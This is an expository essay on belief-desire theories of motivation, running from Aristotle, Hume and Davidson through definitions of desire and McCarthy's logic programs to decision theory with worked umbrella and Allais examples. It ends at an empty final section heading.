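# Belief-desire models of agent motivation and their formal representation in artificial agents

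## How beliefs and desires explain action

A belief-desire model explains an agent's actions by what the agent wants and what it takes to be true. Philosophers have explained action this way since Aristotle, and researchers in economics, psychology and artificial intelligence have written versions of the model as equations, logics and computer programs. Most people also explain one another's behaviour this way most of the time. *Folk psychology* is the philosophers' term for this everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do from their beliefs, desires and similar states.

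A woman leaves her desk and walks to the kitchen. Asked why, she says she wanted tea and believed there was some there. This explanation relies on a further belief that she doesn't mention, that walking to the kitchen will help her get the tea. A belief that doing one thing will bring about, or help to bring about, another is a *means-end belief*, and it connects her desire to her action. Her beliefs about the kitchen would give her no reason to get up if she didn't want tea, and if she wanted tea but lacked those beliefs, she might go to a café or stay at her desk.

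A belief can explain an action even if it is false. If a woman walks to the kitchen because she wants tea and believes there is some there, that explanation holds even if her flatmate finished the tea last night. Inferring her belief and desire from the action is less certain, because many pairs of belief and desire would lead to the same walk. An observer who sees only the walk could equally suppose that she wanted to feed the cat and believed the cat food was in the kitchen.

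### Contents and kinds of desire

Beliefs and desires are both *propositional attitudes*, meaning that each is a stance towards a proposition, a way things could be. Someone can believe that she will drink tea soon, and she can also want that to be true. This view is harder to defend for desire, because people say that they want tea, and tea is not a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the usual defence with a tea drinker called Nora. If Nora wants tea, drinking a cup in the near future would satisfy her, but having a cup without drinking it would not, and drinking one someday probably would not either. Her desire therefore has more structure than the word "tea" shows. A formal model needs that structure, because it can derive an action from a desire and a belief only if their contents connect. Some philosophers still hold that at least some desires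 are simply for objects, partly because animals seem to want things without grasping propositions.

An agent has an *intrinsic* desire for something it wants at least partly for its own sake, and an *instrumental* desire for something it wants only as a means. The woman may want tea for its own sake, but she wants to be in the kitchen only because the tea is there. One desire can combine both motives, as when a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would otherwise lose sleep. On the common account reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reasoning about means produces instrumental desires. In a rational agent, their strength increases with the strength of the original desire and the apparent usefulness of the means.

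Desires can also be *occurrent*, meaning that they currently play some part in the agent's mind, or *standing*, meaning that they do not. Someone may want new skates for months but think of them only now and then. Agents don't always act on their occurrent desires. A person making breakfast can still feel a desire to go back to bed. Some philosophers deny that standing desires are desires and treat them as dispositions to produce occurrent ones. But standing desires seem to explain some things in their own right. For example, Nora notices a new tin of tea on someone else's counter because she has a lasting interest in what tea is available to her.

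### Aristotle, Hume and Davidson

In chapter 7 of *De Motu Animalium* (*Motion of Animals*), Aristotle presented the pattern as a piece of reasoning that ends in an action, which later writers call the *practical syllogism*. Appetite supplies "I want to drink", perception or thought supplies "this is drink", and the animal drinks at once, provided nothing prevents it. He wrote that the premises are "of the good and of the possible". In another example, a man needs a covering, and a coat is a covering, so he must make a coat. To have the coat he must first have some material B, and to have B he must first have A, so he begins with A. He reasons back from the end to something he can do now. Earlier in the treatise, Aristotle had reduced everything that moves a living creature to "mind and desire".

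David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), argued that beliefs and desires contribute unequally to action. Reason finds out what is true and what causes what, but these findings don't move anyone who is indifferent to both the cause and the effect. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. The impulse to act "arises not from reason, but is only directed by it", which is why Hume called reason the "slave of the passions". He counted as passions both violent feelings and calm ones, such as kindness to children, which people mistake for reason because they produce so little disturbance. He also noticed that instrumental desires depend on beliefs in a way that other desires do not. Once a person learns that a means will not work, they stop wanting to use it. A woman going to the kitchen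 for tea loses interest in going when she hears that the tin is empty, though she may want tea as much as before.

The modern *Humean theory of motivation* holds that every action requires a desire and that belief alone never moves an agent. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, defends a strong version in which a desire and a suitable means-end belief are the only mental states an action requires. Hume himself would not have stated the theory in terms of propositional attitudes, because he thought that a passion has no "representative quality" and refers to other objects no more than being thirsty or over five feet tall does.

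By the middle of the twentieth century, many philosophers accepted that beliefs and desires explain actions but denied that they cause them. On their view, which owed much to Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, a reason explains an action by redescribing it so that its point becomes clear, as when we explain a driver's raised arm by calling it a signal. Donald Davidson attacked this position in his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the dispute, holds him mainly responsible for making the causal view dominant again.

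Davidson explained an action by its *primary reason*, which consists of a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and the agent's belief that this action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include desires, but also moral views, aesthetic principles and passing whims. A primary reason explains an action under a particular description. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson counted this as one action with four descriptions. The man's wish to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch, but it is not a reason for alerting the prowler.

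A primary reason justifies an action in a thin sense, since it shows that from the agent's point of view there was something to be said for acting. Davidson's central argument is that this cannot be the whole explanation, because a person can have a reason for an action and perform it, but not for that reason. Suppose the woman wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen, but goes there because she smells burning. Her desire for tea and her belief about where it is give her a reason to go, but according to Davidson they don't explain why she went, because they didn't cause her to go. He supported this view partly by arguing that opponents who rejected causation had no other account of the "because" in "she went because she wanted tea".

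One objection to Davidson's view that reasons cause actions was that beliefs and desires are states, while causes seem to be events. Davidson replied that people often cite states as causes, as when a bridge collapses because of a structural defect, and that there is usually an associated event, such as a driver noticing a turn. Another objection was that causes seem to require laws, yet there is no strict law that people with a given desire and belief will act on them. He answered that someone who sees a rock break a window knows what broke it without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. Some law must cover the case, but it may be stated in terms of neurology or physics rather than reasons.

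This defence has a limitation that matters for formal models. The consideration later identified as the reason for an action was often one of several at the time. Davidson accepted that a theory that predicts action would have to measure the relative force of competing desires and beliefs, and that the practical syllogism cannot do this because it shows an action as falling under a single reason. He also said that his two conditions, a suitable belief-desire pair and a causal link, were not enough to define acting for a reason.

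### Direction of fit

If a belief and a desire can have the same content, something else must distinguish them. The usual answer is their *direction of fit*, which is usually illustrated with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), quoted at length in Frost's *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises* (2012). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may match word for word. If the shopper's list has butter on it but he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list would not correct it. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list and can be corrected by changing the word.

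An agent should adjust its beliefs to fit the world, but try to adjust the world to fit its desires. Suppose a woman wants tea and believes there is some in a tin. If she opens the tin and finds it empty, her belief is wrong and she should give it up. Her desire for tea is unsatisfied but not wrong, so she can keep it and go to the shop.

The idea is intuitive but harder to state than it looks. Anscombe's list expresses an intention, and she remarked that it would have the same relation to the shopping if it were an order from the man's wife. Later philosophers applied the idea to desire in general. The words "should" and "is to" also need explaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two readings and reports little sign of agreement. On the normative reading, beliefs ought to fit the world and the world ought to fit desires, though it is hard to see why the world ought to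 fit cruel or silly ones. On the causal reading, the world tends to produce beliefs that are true of it, and desires tend to produce a world that satisfies them.

Frost goes further and calls the idea of direction of fit hopeless. Its defenders treat the two directions as one relation running opposite ways, but Frost argues that no single relation can describe both, because beliefs aim at truth in a different way from how desires aim at being realised. On Frost's reading, Anscombe was contrasting mistakes in judgment with mistakes in performance, so the counterpart of a false belief is a botched action, not a desire. For a machine, the causal reading at least suggests checking whether the system revises a stored value or acts on its surroundings when that value disagrees with a sensor reading.

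### A program with and without a desire

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, took up the subject after hearing the philosopher Jonathan Dancy lecture at Stanford in May 1989. In his unfinished draft *Notes on Cognitive Theories of Motivation* (1989), he asked what a program would need in order to act on its beliefs.

The program stores sentences in a logical language. Its sensors add sentences that describe what they detect, and a reasoning procedure adds sentences that follow from these. McCarthy called the sentences in one data structure the program's beliefs because they function as beliefs do. These parts only let the program reason, so to make it act he added sentences of the form `decide_to_do(x)` and a subroutine that looks for them among the beliefs. When the subroutine finds one and the program can do x immediately, the program does x.

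Now give the program a single rule about action:

`empty_stomach → decide_to_do(eat)`

The sensors report an empty stomach, the program infers that it has decided to eat, and it eats. McCarthy observed that one could regard this system as having no desires. The link from stomach to eating is close to a reflex, and if a user asked the program whether it was hungry it would not answer yes, because its database holds no sentence to that effect. He then broke the rule in two:

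`empty_stomach ∧ (other conditions) → want(eat)`

`want(eat) ∧ (other conditions) → decide_to_do(eat)`

The symbol ∧ means "and". An empty stomach now leads to a desire to eat, which leads to eating, and each step can fail separately. Suppose the first set of conditions requires that the program is not ill and the second that it is not in a meeting. If it is ill, an empty stomach produces no desire to eat. If it is well but in a meeting, it wants to eat but does not. McCarthy thought this flexibility might be practically essential in a system meant to behave as people do, and that human desires probably work as intermediaries in the same way.

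He also thought that the desire was "not logically fundamental". If A is the first set of conditions and B is the second, the two rules can be combined into `empty_stomach ∧ A ∧ B → decide_to_do(eat)`, which makes the program eat on exactly the same occasions without using `want(eat)`. But the two-rule program holds the sentence `want(eat)` during the meeting, so it can report the desire and use it in other rules. An intermediate state also reduces the number of rules needed as a system grows. If any of three circumstances can cause hunger, and hunger can lead to any of four actions depending on the situation, linking them directly takes twelve rules, while linking them through `want(eat)` takes seven.

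McCarthy's example still lacks something that the tea case has, because eating is the very thing the program wants and no means-end belief enters. His notation extends easily enough:

`want(drink(tea)) ∧ in(tea, kitchen) → decide_to_do(go(kitchen))`

If either sentence on the left is deleted, the program stays where it is. Both sentences sit in the same store, though, and by McCarthy's definition both are beliefs. Their form doesn't give them opposite directions of fit, so the difference has to come from how the program maintains them. If the program finds the tea tin empty, it should remove `in(tea, kitchen)` and keep `want(drink(tea))`. Once it has had a cup of tea, it should remove the want. Ordinary logic cannot do this because new information never cancels an old conclusion. McCarthy gave his program nonmonotonic inference, which allows new information to cancel old conclusions.

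McCarthy concluded that certain entities "could be classified as beliefs or not according to convenience", and that the rival philosophical accounts were so nearly equivalent that much of the argument between them was pointless. He has a strong case for the one-rule program. A Humean can call the rule a desire because it disposes the program to eat, an opponent can reply that a belief about the stomach alone made the program eat, and both describe the same code. His conclusion is less convincing for the longer programs, because a programmer can inspect a system's design to see whether it has a separate state that it can report, keep while its beliefs change, and use to choose among several actions. In *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality* (1990), McCarthy also concedes that his starting picture of a mental state, as a set of believed sentences, is in general too simple.

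Philosophers have also redrawn the line between belief and desire. *Refitting the Mirrors*, by Miracchi and Carter, describes Timothy Williamson's proposal that to desire something is to believe that it is good. A single state would then have two directions of fit: the world is supposed to match the mind with respect to the thing desired, and the mind is supposed to match the world with respect to that thing's goodness. Formal models draw the line in other ways, using probabilities and utilities, stored goals, target values, predictions or learned rewards where McCarthy used sentences. Each model raises the question of which parts function as beliefs, which function as desires, and whether the division is a real feature of the agent or a convenience for the person describing it.

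## What a desire is

Identifying the desire in a formal model requires knowing what makes a state a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of Nora, who wants tea, to list many typical effects of desire. She tends to make herself a cup, enjoys the thought of it, keeps thinking about it, and feels that tea is a good idea. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects, if any, makes her state a desire. Five definitions each treat one feature as essential and the others as usual but not essential. In these definitions, p stands for what the agent wants to be true, such as that she drinks some tea soon.

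Several terms related to desire matter to the arguments. A wish is a positive attitude towards something the agent cannot bring about. *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017) gives the example of wishing that Mozart had lived longer. An urge pushes someone towards an action whether or not she sees any point in it. Hunger and thirst are drives, bodily pressures that can move an animal even if it has no idea what would relieve them. A desire can be for a single outcome, whereas a preference ranks one outcome above another. A goal is an outcome the agent is pursuing, and she may want many things she does not pursue. A person values what she judges to be good, so she can value exercise without wanting to go to the gym.

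Philosophers also use "desire" as a technical term for any mental state that motivates, as PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* notes. By this definition, there is a desire behind every action, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out, so the Humean theory of motivation would be trivially true.

### Desire as a disposition to act

The action-based definition of desire is the most widely held. In its simplest version, an agent desires p when it is disposed to act in ways that bring p about. People don't always act on their dispositions, so someone can crave a mango and still be unwilling to go to the shop for one. But this version counts some dispositions as desires when they aren't. For example, a woman with a stutter is disposed to act in ways that make her stutter, but she doesn't want to stutter.

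In Michael Smith's version, which is the best known, an agent desires p when it is disposed to do whatever it believes is likely to bring p about. The stutter no longer counts as a desire, because it does not depend on the woman's beliefs about how to produce it. If she came to believe that speaking faster would make her stutter, she wouldn't speak faster for that reason.

Dennis Stampe found a case that the added belief doesn't exclude. A nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault, which would lose him the point. The belief unnerves him so much that he serves in just that way. He has done what he believed would cause a double fault, but he didn't want one. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau deal with this case by defining a desire as a state whose *function* is to produce actions that satisfy it, in the sense in which the function of a heart is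 to pump blood. The player's belief causes the double fault, but that is not its function. A defender of Smith's version could also stress the word "whatever", since the player is not disposed to hit the ball into the crowd, which he knows would be a fault too.

Warren Quinn imagined a man who tries to turn on every radio he sees that is off. He isn't trying to hear music, news or even noise, and he sees nothing good in the radio's being on. Yet he will press whichever button he believes will work, so on Smith's definition he wants radios to be on. Quinn accepted that such a state might causally explain why the man turns on a particular radio, but denied that it would "make the act sensible". The case is awkward for Davidson's thin sense of justification, because even from the man's own point of view there seems to have been nothing to be said for the action.

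Smith (2012), in *Four objections to the standard story of action (and four replies)*, is willing to call the man's urge to turn on radios a desire. Like ordinary desires, the urge would have no effect if he had a stronger contrary disposition. Döring and Eker, whose argument Lauria and Deonna summarise, also favour a motivational view, but they think the man has a mere urge. A desire, they suggest, involves wider dispositions, such as a readiness to form long-term plans and policies. They add that supposing he thinks it good for radios to be on would not help, because that opinion would be as puzzling as the behaviour. Lauria and Deonna are not convinced, since an odd desire might still justify an action. If a woman did see turning on radios as good, leaving them off would seem irrational.

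How much the radio man example matters depends on what desires are supposed to do. Someone who only wants to explain and predict behaviour can accept Smith's answer, but anyone who thinks that desires must also give the agent a reason to act will want an account of desire that includes something more.

The action-based definition may also exclude too much. A person can apparently want pi to be a rational number, though no action could make it one. Some defenders reply that this is only a wish. Others hold that the person is still disposed to act, though reasonable people are unlikely to act on that disposition. Calling the attitude a wish is less convincing for another of the encyclopedia's examples, wanting a committee to decide in one's favour regardless of what one does. That outcome is possible, and most people would say that they wanted it.

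Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, a species of intelligent creatures rooted to the ground and incapable of any behaviour. They have thoughts, emotions and a deep interest in the local weather. They seem to want sunshine, yet they are not disposed to do anything about it. A defender of the dispositional view may reply that they would bring about sunshine if they could. Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, warns that this reply makes the conditions for exercising a disposition so broad that anyone with a desire has the disposition automatically. The function-based variant does no better, since it is hard to see how a state could have the function of producing action in a species that has never acted. Defenders can still insist that the Weather Watchers have only wishes, but that looks like a decision about how to use the word "desire".

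### Desire as a disposition to feel pleasure

Strawson held that desire is tied more closely to feeling than to action. On the pleasure-based definition, an agent desires p when it is disposed to be pleased if p seems to be the case and displeased if p seems not to be. The definition needs "seems" because a fan is pleased when she wrongly believes that her team has won, but not when it has won without her knowing. On this definition, the Weather Watchers can want sunshine. The stutterer, the tennis player and the radio man lack the desires that the action-based definition seemed to imply they had, provided that the outcomes don't please them. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees that the Weather Watchers defeat the action-based view, but doubts that Strawson gives an argument for defining desire by pleasure instead.

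Carolyn Morillo held another pleasure-based view, that desires are episodes of pleasure. She identified these episodes with activity in the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system and argued that, together with beliefs, they cause action, which is the role desires play. Her critics reply that pleasure is normally an effect of getting what one wants, and that nothing can be identical with its own effect.

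Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, defends the link between desire and pleasure but thinks that Strawson's definition misdescribes it. Suppose Charlotte wants to watch an obscure sport again only because she doesn't know whether she will get the chance. Once she believes that she will, or that she won't, she loses interest. While she is unsure, she wants to watch it, but she isn't disposed to be pleased on believing that she will. Smithies therefore defines desire in terms of imagination. To desire p is to feel, or be disposed to feel, pleasure in what one imagines when one imagines p, or displeasure in what one imagines when one imagines its opposite. The pleasure must be in the thing imagined, so a person whose toes tingle pleasantly whenever he imagines rain does not, for that reason, want it to rain.

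Smithies uses the radio man to support this definition. He assumes that every intrinsic desire gives the agent some reason to act, and argues that pleasure in the thought of an outcome can provide that reason while a bare disposition to act cannot. Smithies and Weiss had earlier drawn a similar conclusion from the case, treating a desire as a disposition to feel attracted to a prospect or averse to its absence. The argument will not persuade anyone who denies that desires as such give reasons.

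The imagination version also has difficulties. Bob has to walk a long way in the hot sun to buy beer, and neither the walk nor the thought of it gives him any pleasure. Smithies answers that Bob may still be pleased at getting closer to the beer. If he isn't, he doesn't want to walk, and does so only because he wants beer and believes there is no other way to get it. This means giving up the common assumption that anyone who wants an end also wants the necessary means. Another difficulty is that, under this definition, an animal that feels pleasure but cannot imagine things being otherwise has no desires. Smithies accepts that such an animal has only likes and dislikes, but he thinks many animals can imagine what they want.

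One could also require both action and feeling, as Sinhababu (2005) does in *What desire is*. If someone desires an outcome and has in mind an action that she believes can bring it about, she will do it. Her feelings must also respond to how likely she thinks the outcome is. For instance, she may be pleased when it seems more likely. The radio man fails this second condition if he feels nothing at the prospect of a radio being on. The Weather Watchers could satisfy both conditions, because they may never believe that anything they do would change the weather.

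### Value and attention

On the good-based definition, an agent desires p when p appears good to it. Stampe and Graham Oddie, its main defenders, distinguish this appearance from a belief. They note that a man can look like Mikhail Gorbachev to someone who doesn't believe he is Gorbachev. According to Stampe, a person can consistently say that something is good although it doesn't seem good to her, but she can't consistently say that she wants it although it doesn't seem good to her. McCormack (2023) calls this position "perceptualism" and compares it with the view that a desire is a belief about what one has reason to do.

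The definition fits Quinn's intuition about the radio man, to whom nothing about turning on radios appears good. It also allows the Weather Watchers to have desires, since sunshine can appear good to a creature that cannot move. The usual objection is that rats seem to want to escape from cats and to be near other rats, but apparently have no concept of goodness and no perception-like way of representing it. If a rat can want something without representing it as good, it is unclear why people would be different.

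A defender of the good-based definition could answer that representing something as good doesn't require the concept of goodness. Smithies argues that a feeling of pleasure is a positive evaluation of its object, so an animal that enjoys imagining food represents the food as good. This answer is plausible, but it makes the definition hard to distinguish from the pleasure-based one.

Other objections concern people. Döring and Eker claim that someone can go to the kitchen wanting a drink without representing the drink as good in any way. Lauria and Deonna describe a depressed Othello who sees Desdemona's well-being as a good thing but cannot bring himself to desire it. Stampe and Oddie can reply that he *judges* it to be good but that it no longer *appears* good to him. This reply is consistent, but it needs a way to tell what appears good to someone without relying on what that person wants.

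T. M. Scanlon's attention-based definition appeals to reasons instead of goodness. An agent desires p if its attention turns insistently to considerations that seem to count in favour of p. Scanlon offered this as a sufficient condition, and it suits occurrent desires best. For a standing desire, one could require only that the agent be disposed to have its attention drawn to such considerations. The radio man does not meet the condition, because nothing strikes him as counting in favour of turning on a radio.

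The rat is also a problem for Scanlon's view if it cannot recognise anything as a reason. Critics whom Smithies cites object that the view over-intellectualises desire, since small children and animals want things without seeing anything as a reason. The encyclopedia also gives the case of Katie, who wants Ohio State to win a football game. Her desire draws her attention to news of the game and to people discussing it, neither of which is a reason for Ohio State to win. A defender could widen the definition to cover attention to any information that bears on p, and a rat that listens for a cat would then meet it. But curiosity also directs attention to such information, so the wider definition would need something more to distinguish desire from curiosity.

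### Desire as what drives learning

Fred Dretske proposed that an agent's desires determine which outcomes cause it to learn. Timothy Schroeder developed this into a full definition, on which an organism desires p when it uses representations of p to drive *reward-based learning*. In this unconscious process, success strengthens the behaviour that led to it. Suppose Nora turns left in an unfamiliar corridor, finds a kettle and has some tea. If representing herself as drinking tea makes her more likely to turn left next time, she desires tea.

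This definition allows the rat to have desires, because a rat can learn from rewards without any concept of the good. The tennis player doesn't want a double fault if double-faulting doesn't reinforce the serve that led to it. Quinn doesn't say whether a radio's coming on reinforces what the radio man did, so we can't tell whether he wants it to come on. The definition also explains how a sleepy parent can be less disposed to act for her child's benefit than when she is wide awake, without wanting the child's welfare any less. If the strength of a desire were simply the strength of a disposition to act, it would fall as she got tired, but the amount of learning that an outcome would cause need not change in the same way.

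The main objection is that the definition has little to do with what people mean by "desire". It allows a creature to want sunny days without enjoying them, minding cloudy ones or being moved to do anything about either. Even Strawson's Weather Watchers have feelings about the weather. Schroeder answers that desire is a natural kind, whose nature science has to discover, as chemists discovered the composition of water. In his view, the reward system is the common cause of the actions, pleasures and thoughts that people associate with desire, and its output is a learning signal. Morillo focuses on the same system but takes its activity to be pleasure, so their disagreement is partly a question for neuroscience.

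According to holistic theories, a creature has a desire if it has enough of the typical features of desire, and no single feature is essential. Defenders of these theories rarely say how many features are enough. This vagueness causes few problems for people and most animals, because the features usually occur together in them.

### What each definition would require of a machine

An engineer could build a machine with only one of these features, and whether it had desires would then depend on the definition used. A machine's states could get their function from its design or training, whereas an animal's get theirs from biology.

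| Definition | What a machine would need in order to desire p |
|---|---|
| Action-based | A disposition to do whatever it believes is likely to bring p about or, on the function-based variant, a state whose function is to produce such actions |
| Pleasure-based | Feeling, with a disposition to be pleased when p seems to be the case and displeased when it doesn't |
| Good-based | A representation of p as good, distinct from a belief that p is good |
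| Attention-based | Attention that keeps returning to apparent reasons in favour of p |
| Learning-based | A representation of p that drives reward-based learning |

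## Degrees of belief and desire: probability and utility

A woman leaving for work wants to stay dry but would rather not carry an umbrella, and she thinks it probably won't rain. Practical syllogisms give her reasons both to take the umbrella and to leave it, but they don't show which reason is stronger. Decision theory, the study of how choices should follow from beliefs and desires, compares such reasons using two kinds of number. A *credence* is a degree of belief, written as a probability from 0 to 1. A *utility* is a number for how strongly an agent wants an outcome. The *expected utility* of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credence in each. According to the standard theory, a rational agent prefers the option with the highest expected utility.

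### Ramsey's method

In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey described a way to measure both a person's degrees of belief and her degrees of desire from her preferences. This is difficult because a preference depends on both. If someone turns down a bet on rain, she may doubt that it will rain, or she may not care about the prize. Ramsey solved this by starting with a proposition in which her degree of belief must be one half. A simplified version of his procedure follows.

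First, find an *ethically neutral* proposition, one whose truth makes no difference to her in itself. Suppose this is the proposition that a coin in a closed box shows heads. Choose two prizes that she values differently, such as a cake and a biscuit, and offer her two bets. The first pays the cake on heads and the biscuit on tails, and the second pays the biscuit on heads and the cake on tails. If she is indifferent between them, her credence in heads is 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* gives the algebra. Let b be her credence in heads, and let c and d be the utilities of the cake and the biscuit. Her indifference means that

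b × c + (1 − b) × d = b × d + (1 − b) × c

which rearranges to (2b − 1)(c − d) = 0. Since she values the prizes differently, c − d is not zero, so b must be 0.5.

Next, we can use the coin to build a scale of utility. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so we set getting nothing at 0 and the cake at 10. We offer her a bet that pays the cake on heads and nothing on tails, and look for something she would find exactly as good if she could have it for certain. If that is a cup of tea, tea is worth 5. If she finds the biscuit as good as a bet that pays tea on heads and nothing on tails, the biscuit is worth 2.5. We can use further bets to find the utilities of other outcomes.

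Finally, we can use the scale to measure her credence in rain. A bet that gives her the cake if it rains and nothing otherwise has an expected utility of 10 times that credence. If she prefers this bet to the biscuit but prefers tea to the bet, her credence is between 0.25 and 0.5. If she is indifferent between the bet and a prize with utility 3, her credence is 0.3.

The procedure assumes that she already maximises expected utility, that her credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1, and that she values the cake equally in wet and dry weather, and it cannot test these assumptions. Philosophers have also questioned ethical neutrality, and Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* offers a theorem that does not require it.

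### Representation theorems

Ramsey only sketched a proof that preferences of the right kind yield credences and utilities. Such a result, called a *representation theorem*, shows that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, there are a probability function and a utility function such that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem in 1944 for lotteries with known probabilities. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) contains the best-known theorem that also derives the probabilities from preferences.

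Savage separated states, outcomes and acts. States are features of the world that the agent is unsure of and cannot control, such as rain. Outcomes are what the agent cares about, such as getting wet. An act assigns an outcome to every state. The agent therefore has beliefs about states and desires for outcomes.

Savage's first axiom requires preferences to be complete, so that the agent can compare any two acts, and transitive, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. The usual argument for transitivity is that an agent who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would pay for each trade around the cycle and end up with what it started with, but less money. Another axiom, the *sure-thing principle*, requires an agent choosing between two acts to ignore any state in which they have the same outcome. Savage also assumed that the value of an outcome does not depend on the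 state in which it occurs, and that the size of a prize does not affect which event an agent would rather stake it on. These two assumptions make it possible to infer beliefs from preferences. For example, if a woman prefers a bet that wins her a cake if it rains to one that wins her the same cake if it snows, she thinks rain is more likely.

When an agent's preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms, exactly one probability function represents the agent's beliefs. The utility function is fixed except for its zero and unit, much as a temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. A utility of 10 therefore means nothing by itself, and comparing two people's utilities does not show which of them wants something more.

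People's preferences often violate the sure-thing principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives a version of a problem the economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s, in which someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
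| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 but L3 to L4. In each pair, the last column is the same for both lotteries, and without that column L1 is identical to L3 and L2 to L4. No assignment of utilities to these sums of money can reproduce both preferences. A defender of the theory can answer that winning nothing is worse when one could have had $2,400 for certain, so the two zeros in the first column are different outcomes. This is plausible as psychology, but if theorists may redescribe outcomes freely, the theory can fit any preferences.

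Savage's theorem also requires the agent to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, including impossible ones. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't.

### Jeffrey's formula and the umbrella

Richard Jeffrey's theory, published in 1965, avoids such acts by treating acts, states and outcomes all as propositions. "I take the umbrella", "it rains" and "I take the umbrella and it rains" are all things that can be true or false, and an agent can have a credence in each and also want it to some degree. The agent ranks only propositions that it considers possible. The *desirability* of a proposition A is the average value of the ways in which A could be true, weighted by credence:

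V(A) = Σ P(S given A) × V(A and S)

The symbol Σ means that one adds up the results for all the states S, which must cover every possibility without overlapping.

Suppose the woman's credence in rain is 0.3 whether or not she takes the umbrella, and that she values the four combinations as follows.

| | Rain | Dry | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 8 | 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4 |
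| Leave it | 0 | 10 | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.0 |

She takes the umbrella, although she thinks it probably won't rain and would prefer not to carry it if it doesn't. If r is her credence in rain, taking the umbrella is worth 8 − 2r and leaving it is worth 10 − 10r. These are equal when r is 0.25, so she leaves it at home when r is lower than that.

If her credence in rain is only 0.2 and her values are the same, taking the umbrella is worth 7.6 and leaving it is worth 8.0, so she leaves it. But if she also hates getting wet, so that being caught without an umbrella is worth −5, leaving it is worth 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 10 = 7.0, and she takes it again. An observer who saw only that she took the umbrella could not tell whether she thought rain fairly likely, or thought it less likely but cared more about staying dry. Collins (1996), in *Supposition and Choice*, makes the same distinction for changes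 over time. An option's value can change because the agent's beliefs or underlying values change.

Jeffrey's formula uses the probability of a state *given* the act, which matters when the act affects the state. A smoker deciding whether to quit can use her credence that she will live to eighty if she quits and her credence that she will if she doesn't. The sure-thing principle is only reasonable if the states are independent of the acts, so Savage's theory would need a different set of states. But an act can also be evidence of something it does not cause, and causal decision theorists think this should not count in its favour. They keep the weighted average but change how the agent supposes it has acted.

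Desirability also differs from everyday desire in that, on the usual interpretation, V(A) measures how welcome the news that A is true would be. News that the agent is already certain of makes no difference, so the desirability of A approaches a neutral value as the agent's credence in A approaches 1. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) traces this idea to Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates claims that nobody can desire what they already have. The idea also bears on David Lewis's argument that desires cannot be beliefs about what is good, discussed in the next section.

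### How far preferences fix the numbers

An observer of the umbrella choice could distinguish the two women's credences by seeing more choices. If each woman could choose to win a cake either if it rains or if a draw with a 25% chance succeeds, the woman whose credence in rain is 0.3 would choose rain, and the woman whose credence is 0.2 would choose the draw. Savage's theorem yields a single probability function because it assumes an enormous number of such choices and assumes that a prize has the same value in every state.

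Jeffrey's theory does not make that last assumption. Ethan Bolker proved its representation theorem in the 1960s. In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, as it is now called, an agent's preferences generally do not determine even its credences uniquely. Suppose that Ada and Beth care only about the weather.

| | Credence in dry | Value of dry | Credence in wet | Value of wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.6 | 10 | 0.4 | −15 |
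| Beth | 0.4 | 15 | 0.6 | −10 |

For both women, credence times value is 6 for a dry day and −6 for a wet one. Ada thinks it will probably be dry and Beth thinks it will probably be wet, yet they rank all propositions about the weather and tosses of a fair coin in the same order. For example, "it is dry, or it is wet and the coin lands heads" has a value of 3.75 for Ada and about 4.29 for Beth, and both rank it above no news and below a certain dry day. A bet on the weather would reveal the difference in their beliefs only if the prize were worth as much to each of them on a wet day as on a dry one.

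This freedom does not arise in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory because, as *Probability Is Real and Value Is Complex* points out, the probabilities are given in advance. In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, it disappears if there is no limit to how good or bad things can be. Economists who think that choices are the only evidence of belief see the freedom as a serious defect. The philosopher James Joyce sees it as a correct result, since he doesn't think beliefs should be reduced to preferences. In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, he proposes starting with two rankings, one of what the agent finds more likely and one of what it prefers. With suitable axioms for both, the credences are unique. Ada and Beth would then differ from the start, because Ada ranks dry as more likely than wet.

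### States of mind or summaries of choice

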